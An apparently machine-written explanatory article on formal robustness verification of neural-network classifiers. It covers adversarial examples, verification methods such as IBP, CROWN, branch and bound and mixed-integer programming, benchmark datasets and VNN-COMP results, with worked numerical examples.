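# Formal robustness verification of neural networks: from synthetic toy datasets to real image datasets

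## What robustness verification asks, and what makes a dataset synthetic or real

Formal robustness verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove mathematically, rather than check by testing, that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and compute a score for each possible class. The classifier's answer, or label, is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

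Robustness verification grew out of a security problem that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that a deliberately chosen change to an input could defeat neural networks and an older kind of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that differs from a legitimate one by a small, designed change and that the network mislabels. The two images can look identical to a person. Random noise rarely causes such an error unless it is large, but a computer can find a small change that does so with little computation, so good results on ordinary noisy images are weak evidence about the worst case.

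### Local robustness

A proof that small changes do no harm must cover a defined set of changed inputs, called the perturbation set. This set is usually a box, in which each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. The largest change to any single value is the max-norm distance between the two images, written ‖x′ − x‖∞. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) also describes sets that limit the sum of the absolute changes, or their Euclidean length. For an input of two numbers, these three sets are a square, a diamond and a disc. When brightness is scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε is often a value such as 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight of the brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

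Write t for the true class of an input x, and fⱼ(x) for the score of class j. The network is locally robust at x, for a given ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and every class j other than t: fₜ(x′) > fⱼ(x′).

Li and colleagues restate this as a minimisation problem. The margin over class j is fₜ(x′) − fⱼ(x′), and the network is locally robust exactly when the smallest margin in the perturbation set is above zero for every rival class.

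Local robustness must hold for every allowed perturbation, which can be checked by hand for a simple enough classifier. Suppose a classifier has two input values and two classes, and the margin of the true class is 3x₁ − 2x₂. At x = (0.5, 0.4) the margin is 0.7. If each value can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the margin by 5ε. The classifier is therefore locally robust at ε = 0.1, where the margin never drops below 0.2, but not at ε = 0.2, where it can reach −0.3. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs without testing each one. In a ReLU network the margin is piecewise linear and the worst perturbation is no longer obvious, so the verifier has to bound the margin in other ways. Testing every image is infeasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and even if each can only stay the same or move one brightness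 step up or down, the number of images in the perturbation set has 1,466 digits.

Choosing ε requires judgement. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a negligible ε gives a result that does not reflect the network's real robustness, while a very large one admits images so different that another label would be reasonable. A proof about a small pixel box also covers few of the corruptions that affect real pictures, such as blur, rain or a change of brightness. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, distinguish robustness to such corruptions from robustness to deliberate attacks.

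### Attacks, proofs and timeouts

An attack searches for an adversarial example. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the perturbation set and repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, returning to the set whenever a step leaves it. If PGD finds a misclassified input, the network is not locally robust there. Failing to find one does not prove robustness, because attacks are heuristics and can miss adversarial examples that exist (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

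A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. According to *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a result is commonly inconclusive because the verifier ran out of time or could not fully resolve the network's non-linear functions. A timeout shows only that the verifier did not finish within its time limit, so the network may or may not be robust.

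A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Meng and colleagues use the logician's definition of completeness, that every true statement has a proof. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust, but it never declares a network robust when the set contains an adversarial example. Meng and colleagues observe that soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time are hard to achieve together, and that recent tools mostly give up completeness.

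In the 2026 edition of the Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual contest between verifiers, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof, because generally nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

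Even the check on counterexamples can be inconclusive, because the definitions assume exact arithmetic but computers round. Two programs that run the same network can therefore disagree about an input very close to a decision boundary. For this reason, the 2026 rules put counterexamples whose outputs meet the specification only to within 10⁻⁴ in a separate class. These earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

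### Three accuracies

Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network labels correctly and for which a given attack finds no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness at the stated ε. Take an invented test set of 100 images, with a sound verifier:

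| What happens to the image | Images | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label before any change | 12 | no | no | no |
| Correct label, attack succeeds | 21 | yes | no | no |
| Attack fails, verifier finds a counterexample | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Attack fails, verifier times out | 11 | yes | yes | no |
| Attack fails, verifier finds a proof | 52 | yes | yes | yes |
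| Accuracy | 100 | 88% | 67% | 52% |

This network is correct and robust on between 52% and 63% of the images. The exact share is unknown because the verifier timed out on 11 of them. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls this share the true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, and attacks give an upper bound. The 12 misclassified images do not count towards it, whatever the verifier proves about them. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

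Timeouts can be so numerous that it is unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% and timeouts on 6.58% of the 10,000 test images, while the wider one has 60.28% and 14.33%. Any of the timed-out images might be robust, so the robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The narrower network is easier to certify, but the ranges overlap, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

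All three accuracies are also averages over particular test inputs. Researchers commonly use them to estimate a network's general robustness, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that this estimate does not guarantee robustness in the neighbourhood of an unchecked input.

### Five kinds of test problem

In this literature, "synthetic" is a loose term for problems that differ a good deal in what their designer knows and what a verifier has to handle.

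The simplest synthetic datasets consist of generated points in the plane, for example on two circles, with labels assigned by a rule. Researchers can plot the network's output over the whole plane and compare it with the verifier's results. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (2020) uses such a dataset because there was no earlier method to compare with. Its plot shows one class in a large region at the top right and a small region at the lower left, along with the adversarial regions that the verifier finds.

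When data come from a high-dimensional distribution with a known formula, the designer still knows the rule that assigns the labels but can no longer plot the data. For example, a dataset might consist of two spheres around one centre in 500 dimensions, with one class on each. The gap between the classes is the difference of the radii, so the designer knows that a perfect classifier could tolerate any change whose Euclidean length is less than half that gap. If a trained network tolerates less, the data are not the cause.

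Constructed problems need no data. Researchers build the network or the property by hand or with a generator, often so that the correct answer is known in advance. Ladner and colleagues describe several such problems. SAT ReLU starts from 100 random logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and encodes each as a network with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid where PGD has trouble finding them, so a verifier that reports a proof for such an instance is unsound. The TLL benchmark consists of randomly generated networks with two inputs, and its properties cover the whole square from −2 to 2 rather than a region around a data point. These problems are good tests of a verifier, but they were not meant to resemble perception tasks.

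Rendered or generated images look like photographs but are produced by a program. MetaRoom projects indoor scenes from a dense cloud of measured points, which makes it possible to compute how every pixel changes when a virtual camera moves. The camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The cGAN benchmark makes the image generator part of the network under test. The verifier then handles five inputs, a distance and four numbers for the surroundings, although the generated image has 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

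Most people use "real data" to mean photographs and scans, such as scans of handwritten digits. No rule gives the true label of such an image after it is changed. The proof assumes that every image in the perturbation set has the same true label as the original. Almost nobody would dispute this for a small enough ε, but the distance at which the assumption fails is unknown.

ACAS Xu, which appears in nearly every comparison of verifiers, is a family of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs. ACAS Xu fits none of the five kinds above. Its application is real, but its inputs are not images, and quick proofs on it are little evidence of how a verifier will perform on toy points or photographs.

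### The image datasets

Six datasets recur in work on images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes two of them, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 60,000 colour images, including 10,000 for testing. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has more than 50,000 images that vary widely in size, so its users rescale them to fit their networks.

| Dataset | Content | Size in pixels | Values per image | Classes |
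|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects and others, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 |
| GTSRB | traffic signs, colour | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250; VNN-COMP networks take 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 2,700 to 12,288 after rescaling | 43 |
| TinyImageNet | varied photographs, colour | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 200 |
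| ImageNet | varied photographs, colour | varies; commonly 224 × 224 after rescaling | 150,528 | 1,000 |

Researchers sometimes shrink images so that current verification techniques can handle them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), for example, reduces every image in its airport runway experiments to 32 by 32 pixels. The "real images" used in this field are often the size of a thumbnail.

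### How a dataset affects a proof

A verifier does not take a dataset as input. Brau and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, one input and an ε. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives a more general definition, with a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. VNN-COMP adds only a time limit. Whether the training images came from a camera or a formula can therefore matter only through the number of inputs to the network, the network that training produced, the points chosen for checking, and ε.

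The number of inputs allowed to vary depends on the property being verified as well as the image size. In VNN-COMP's ImageNet benchmark, some properties let a single pixel vary and others let all 150,528 values vary, on the same network. A network with few inputs can also be large, as with the TLL networks, which have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters.

The choice of points can shift results just as much. To make the contest harder, the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark drew images from the test set and then removed those that a method needing little compute could verify. The share of these instances that a tool proves is therefore not a certified accuracy and isn't comparable with one.

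The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the data. The GTSRB properties in VNN-COMP use radii of 1 to 15, which make sense only for brightness values from 0 to 255. An ε of 0.1 around a point in the plane may be large or small, depending on how far apart the classes lie. Changing ε usually means changing the network too. Ladner and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 network with 83.54% standard accuracy, 66.04% certified accuracy and 658 timeouts at ε = 2/255. A separately trained network of the same design for ε = 8/255 has 57.19% standard accuracy, 35.49% certified accuracy and 134 timeouts. The second network is much less accurate, and its training presumably made it easier to verify, which would help explain why it has fewer timeouts despite the larger perturbation set.

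Comparing two circles in the plane with CIFAR-10 changes all of these factors at once, so a longer running time on CIFAR-10 does not by itself show that photographs are the cause. Most studies do not separate the factors. According to *Veriphi* (2026), verification research typically evaluates methods on a single dataset or architecture. The CORA benchmark from VNN-COMP comes closer. It uses one network design, seven layers of 250 neurons, trained with three methods on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, so readers can compare training methods with the data held fixed. However, the number of inputs still rises from 784 for MNIST to 3,072 for the two colour sets.

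## How a verifier computes a proof

To prove local robustness, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin of the true class over the entire perturbation set. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive because either the network has an adversarial example or the bound is too loose. Tighter bounds generally take more computation, and much of the research on verifiers concerns this trade-off.

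A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the main methods work. The first neuron receives z₁ = x₁ + x₂, the second receives z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is

m = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

The perturbation set is the square [−1, 1]², which is centered on (0, 0) with ε = 1. This problem is easy to solve by hand. Where both neurons receive positive inputs, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. Where only one does, its output is also at most 2. The smallest margin is therefore 0.5, found all along the edge x₁ = 1, so the network is locally robust.

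### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the values entering a layer lie in a box with centre c and half-width r, the weighted sums Wx + b lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

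In the example, z₁ and z₂ both range over [−2, 2], so both outputs range over [0, 2]. The lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is inconclusive. The margin would be that low only if both outputs equaled 2 at the same input, but the first output reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Each range is correct, but the two ranges don't show which values can occur together.

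Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs only two forward passes through the network, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), so it takes about as much computation as classifying two images. De Palma (2026) says in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that it needs the least computation of any incomplete verifier. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) concede in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that its bounds can be quite weak for general networks. They used it during training, which can produce networks on which the bounds are tight.

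### The triangle relaxation

The ranges also show which neurons cause difficulty. If l ≥ 0, the neuron's output equals its input throughout the perturbation set, and if u ≤ 0, its output is always zero. Either way the neuron is linear and needs no approximation. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, so its input may change sign within the perturbation set, in which case the neuron is not linear there.

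Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed enclosing the bent graph in a set that is easier to handle. Such an enclosure is known as a relaxation. For a neuron with input z and output h, it consists of three linear constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together they describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Once every constraint is linear, a linear programming (LP) solver can find the exact minimum of the margin over the relaxed set. This set contains everything the network can compute, so the minimum is a lower bound on the real margin.

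Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the third constraint becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding it up for the two neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2,

and the margin is at least 0.5 − x₁. Its smallest value on the square is −0.5. This is better than −1.5, because the LP uses the same x₂ for both neurons and the two contributions of x₂ cancel. It still fails, because the relaxation treats each neuron separately. At the point (1, 0), both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but their triangles allow outputs of up to 1.5. The relaxed outputs can therefore add up to 3, while the real ones never exceed 2.

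The LP has variables for every neuron in the network, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) says that solving it takes a lot of computation, especially for large networks. Before setting up the LP, the verifier also needs l and u for every neuron, which it usually gets from a faster method. Tightening these preliminary bounds can shrink the triangle considerably. Its area is −lu/2, so halving both l and u reduces the area to a quarter.

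### Backward linear bounds

CROWN avoids the LP solver by replacing each unstable ReLU with a single line. It starts from the margin and works back towards the inputs. Suppose the current expression contains w·h, where h is the output of an unstable neuron. To keep the expression a valid lower bound, CROWN replaces h as follows:

- if w < 0, with the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l);
- if w ≥ 0, with a lower line αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1.

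The expression is now linear in the inputs of that layer. CROWN replaces those inputs with the weighted sums that produced them and repeats the step for the previous layer, until it reaches a linear function a·x + c of the network's inputs. The smallest value of this function on a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

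In the example, both outputs have the coefficient −1, so CROWN uses the upper lines:

m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − z₁/2 − z₂/2 = 0.5 − x₁.

The lower bound is −0.5, which matches the LP. The whole gain over intervals comes from the last substitution. If CROWN stopped one step earlier and inserted the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂, it would get 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5 again.

CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it can compute in the same way by treating the neuron as the output of a shorter network. It therefore runs one backward pass for the margin and further passes for the hidden layers, which still takes only polynomial time. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN for ReLU and several smooth activation functions, and showed that the earlier method Fast-Lin is a special case. Some current tools,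 such as PyRAT and CORA, instead propagate a set called a zonotope forwards through the network. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope that, like CROWN's linear functions, preserves some of the dependence between neurons. The standard zonotope method also gives −0.5 on the example.

### Optimised slopes

CROWN's bound is valid for every slope α between 0 and 1, but some slopes give tighter bounds than others. The lower bound in the example contains no α, because both coefficients are negative. The slopes do appear in the upper bound on m, which a verifier would need if m were the input to another layer:

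m ≤ 2.5 − α₁z₁ − α₂z₂.

The largest value of the right-hand side on the square is 2.5 + 2·max(α₁, α₂). Setting both slopes to 1 gives an upper bound of 4.5, while setting both to 0 gives 2.5, which is the true maximum.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tunes the slopes by following the gradient of the bound, as training tunes a network's weights. The method, now called α-CROWN, can stop after any number of steps because every intermediate setting of the slopes gives a valid bound. According to Xu and colleagues, it can be roughly 10 to 100 times faster than solving the LP.

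If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the LP. α-CROWN can do better than that LP because the slopes also affect l and u in later layers, so it can tighten these ranges and the final bound together. The LP has to treat l and u as constants to keep its constraints linear.

Joint tuning increases the number of variables, because computing each hidden neuron's range involves its own slopes for all the unstable neurons in earlier layers. For L layers of d neurons, the number of slopes is on the order of L²d². Wang and colleagues reduce it to the order of L²d by sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer.

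### Branch and bound

No choice of slopes raises the example's lower bound above −0.5. Branch and bound can improve this bound by splitting the problem at an unstable neuron into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears.

The basic algorithm keeps a queue that at first contains only the original problem. It takes a case from the queue and computes a lower bound for it. If the bound is positive, it discards the case as proven. Otherwise it splits the case at another neuron and adds both halves to the queue. When the queue is empty, the property holds. The example requires two splits:

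| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 | split at z₁ |
| z₁ < 0 | 2.5 − (z₂/2 + 1) = 1.5 − x₁/2 + x₂/2 | 0.5 | proven |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − z₁ − (z₂/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 | split at z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ = 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | proven |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | 2.5 − z₁ = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | proven |

The three final cases cover the whole square, and the smallest of their bounds, 0.5, is the true minimum. The first split did not improve the bound for the case z₁ ≥ 0, because the second neuron's relaxation still allows an output of 1 at the point (1, 1), where the neuron receives 0 and outputs 0.

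K unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᴷ final cases, although the verifier can often prove a case long before it has split every neuron. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* recorded the cases that the verifier α,β-CROWN generated on five networks. The tree of cases had a size of 163 for one MNIST network and 2,535 for the other, while the trees for the three networks trained on CIFAR-10's colour images ranged from 366 to 896. The dataset alone therefore does not determine how much splitting the verifier does.

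Branch and bound also describes verifiers whose developers thought of them differently, such as Reluplex and Ehlers's tool, Planet. Both came from satisfiability solving, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical constraints. Xu and colleagues credit *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) with bringing many such methods into one framework.

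### Split constraints

CROWN uses a split to make a neuron linear, but it then computes the bound over the entire box, including points that belong to the other case. For example, when z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, and its maximum over the entire box is 4.5, at x₁ = −1. But adding the two constraints gives 2x₁ ≥ 0, so no point with x₁ = −1 belongs to this case, and the correct maximum is 2.5.

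β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds each split constraint to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since z₁ and z₂ are not negative in this case,

m ≤ 2.5 − 2x₁ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, and the upper bound is 2.5. For a lower bound, the verifier reverses the signs of the added terms. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. For fixed multipliers, the amount of computation is of the same order as for CROWN.

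The multipliers also reveal cases that contain no inputs at all. Suppose the example had a third hidden neuron that received x₁ − 0.5. The case z₁ < 0, z₂ < 0 and x₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0 is impossible, because the first two conditions force x₁ below zero. CROWN disregards the conflict and may return a negative bound even after it has split all three neurons, when nothing remains to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete. Their own tool therefore called an LP solver to find impossible cases whenever it got stuck. β-CROWN can add the three constraints to the lower bound with multipliers β, β and 2β:

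βz₁ + βz₂ − 2β(x₁ − 0.5) = β.

The lower bound rises by β, which the verifier can make arbitrarily large. Once the bound is above zero, the verifier can discard the case.

A verifier can also store the conflict. Planet and Reluplex analysed such conflicts to rule out other cases without bounding them. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in VNN-COMP 2026, continues this approach with clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers. In the example, it could record that the three conditions never hold together and skip every later case that contains all three.

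### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every real computation of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. A good cut for the example is

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁.

The inequality can be checked case by case. If both neurons are active, the left side is 2x₁, which is at most 1 + x₁ because x₁ ≤ 1. If only one is active, the left side is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and neither can exceed x₁ + 1. If neither is active, the left side is 0. With this cut, which constrains the two neurons together, the margin is at least 1.5 − x₁, and so at least 0.5, without splitting on either neuron.

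Finding such an inequality is the hard part, and the check above covered the same cases as branch and bound. A cut saves work when, once found, it applies to many cases. It can enter a linear bound with its own multiplier, just as a split constraint does. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, to tighten its bounds.

Other verifiers relax several neurons jointly from the start. Wang and colleagues compared one of these, PRIMA, with plain CROWN and β-CROWN on 1,000 MNIST images. For a network with five layers of 100 neurons, CROWN verified 16.0% of the images in an average of 0.7 seconds per image, PRIMA verified 51.0% in 159 seconds, and β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 69.9% in 102 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 84.2% of the images could be verified.

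### The mixed-integer formulation

A different way to handle the bend in a ReLU is to describe it exactly, with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. Each unstable neuron gets one such variable and four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. Stable neurons need no binary variable. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which general-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can handle. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) are early examples of this method.

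The example has two binary variables, and a solver that runs to completion returns the true minimum of 0.5. It typically starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on h then meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. The solver's first bound is therefore −0.5, as before. It then fixes the binary variables one at a time and solves an LP for each case, which is branch and bound on the neurons.

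In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. Tight preliminary bounds help here too, because each neuron they show to be stable removes a variable. α,β-CROWN still uses this formulation on small networks, with ranges from α-CROWN, according to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for VNN-COMP 2026. For their small MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues gave 80% of the time budget to a mixed-integer solver that tightened l and u for some hidden neurons before they started branch and bound.

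### Choosing what to split

The order of the splits does not affect whether a proof is correct, but it can greatly change the number of cases. A widely used rule, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. The relaxation error gives a rough idea of this improvement. At z = 0, the upper line lies −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU, a gap of 1 for both neurons in the example. Both also have the same weight in the margin, so neither is the better choice. If the second neuron's weight were −0.1, its relaxation could lower the bound by at most 0.1, and the first neuron would be the obvious one to split.

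Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses BaBSR only to shortlist candidate splits. It then tries each one, computes the resulting bounds and keeps the best split. Each decision takes longer, but fewer are needed. On one CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues found that replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000, and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

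A verifier spends some of its computation on inconclusive bounds, such as the one for z₁ ≥ 0 in the example. The tool in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* avoids computing some of these by splitting several neurons at once. The bound usually rises along a sequence of splits, although re-optimised slopes can occasionally lower it, so the tool can jump ahead and then search backwards for the point where the bound turns positive. In tests on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, this cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

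A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the example's square at x₁ = 0, CROWN immediately proves the property on the left half, with a lower bound of about 1.17. In the right half, z₁ and z₂ range over [−1, 2] and the bound is about −0.17. Cutting the right half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1. Three boxes are therefore enough to prove the property, although the smallest bound, 0.1, is below the true minimum. Cutting at x₂ = 0 first would have been a poor choice because both halves would have a bound of −0.17.

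Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. Each cut can narrow the ranges of many neurons in every layer, and halving all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network produces only 32 boxes. Halving all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network would produce a number of boxes with 925 digits. Each cut would also help less. If a neuron depends on all 3,072 values with weights of similar size, halving the range of one value narrows the neuron's range by only about one part in 6,000. Xu and colleagues note that the computation needed for input splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and that many leading verifiers therefore split neurons instead.

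Current tools often use both kinds of split. In VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT split inputs for smaller networks and problems, and neurons for larger ReLU networks, while CORA split both simultaneously. In 2025, α,β-CROWN gained Clip-and-Verify, a method that works with either kind of split. It removes the already proven parts of a case and tightens the ranges for what remains. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it more than halved both problem size and running time on certain networks used in control.

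### Searching for counterexamples first

Many verifiers start with an attack, because if the network is not robust, an attack may quickly find a counterexample, and any effort spent on bounds is wasted. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, Charon, which first searches for the input with the smallest margin. If that margin is zero or less, Charon returns the input as a counterexample. Otherwise it attempts a proof, and if the proof fails, it splits the input region and repeats both steps on each part. When the search finds no counterexample, Charon uses the point with the smallest margin it found to decide which relaxation to try and where to split.

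In the example, an attack that starts at (0.2, 0) increases x₁ until it reaches the edge of the square, where the margin is 0.5, and finds no counterexample. If the constant in the margin were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the same steps would find a counterexample with a margin of −0.5, which would disprove robustness. A failed attack does not prove robustness, partly because the result depends on where the attack starts. In the quarter of the square where x₁ < −|x₂|, both neurons output zero and the gradient is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves.

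SobolBox, a tool that entered VNN-COMP 2026, treats failed searches for counterexamples as evidence. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has seen stay within the limits. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The results cover only the outputs that the search reached, whereas IBP and CROWN enclose all possible outputs.

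After the attack, it makes sense to try fast bounding methods before slow ones. SuperSimple, a baseline tool in the same competition, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the problem. *Cascading Robustness Verification* measured the benefit of such a sequence on an MNIST network. A slow relaxation took 156 minutes and certified 22% of the images. Running a faster LP-based method first cut the total to 72 minutes and raised the certified share to 36%. The share rose because the slow method failed to converge on some images that the faster one could certify.

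### Why GPUs displaced solvers on larger networks

An LP gives at least as tight a bound as CROWN with fixed slopes, so for years most branch-and-bound verifiers solved an LP for every case. But LP solvers are hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). CROWN consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. The network's weights are the same in every case, and only the ranges and split constraints differ, so a GPU can compute bounds for hundreds of cases in one batch.

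Xu and colleagues tested this on three CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of one hour per property. They used batches of 200 to 400 cases and compared their tool with an LP-based verifier, also called BaBSR, that chose neurons by a similar rule. Any difference should therefore come mainly from how the two tools computed bounds. These are the averages for the two larger networks and for the hardest properties of the smallest one:

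| Network | Method | Time (s) | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, hard properties | LP | 2,875 | 1,843 | 35.2% |
| Base, hard properties | α-CROWN on a GPU | 634 | 96,755 | 13.0% |
| Wide | LP | 3,326 | 455 | 50.3% |
| Wide | α-CROWN on a GPU | 375 | 53,481 | 8.5% |
| Deep | LP | 2,855 | 365 | 54.0% |
| Deep | α-CROWN on a GPU | 82 | 1,439 | 1.6% |

On the wide network, the LP-based verifier spent about seven seconds per branch, while the GPU-based verifier using α-CROWN spent about seven milliseconds. The GPU-based verifier went through many more branches and still finished much sooner. Another GPU method, based on Lagrangian decomposition, also avoids LPs and took 628 seconds on the hard properties of the base network, practically the same as α-CROWN.

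Faster, looser bounds have also outperformed relaxations that are tighter than the triangle. Semidefinite programming, which expresses the ReLUs as quadratic constraints and then relaxes those constraints, can give tighter bounds than linear methods. The semidefinite verifier that Wang and colleagues used for comparison took two to three hours per property on a GPU. On one MNIST network, it certified 43.4% of the images and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN certified 70.5% at an average of 21 seconds per image.

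The eight highest-ranked tools in VNN-COMP 2026 all ran on machines with a GPU, although NNV, in fifth place, used it only for a method with probabilistic guarantees. PyRAT had run on a machine without a GPU the year before. Several of these tools still need a licence for the Gurobi solver, though α,β-CROWN needs it only for certain benchmarks. Vibecheck, which came second, combines nearly all the techniques described above, including mixed-integer programming, α-CROWN-style slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

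## What experiments on synthetic data show, and what carries over to images

Low certified accuracy on photographs is hard to interpret. The classes may lie so close together that no classifier could be robust, the trained network may be less robust than it could be, or the verifier may fail to prove robustness that exists. Synthetic data can help separate these explanations because the designer knows how the inputs and labels were generated.

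### A whole input space in two dimensions

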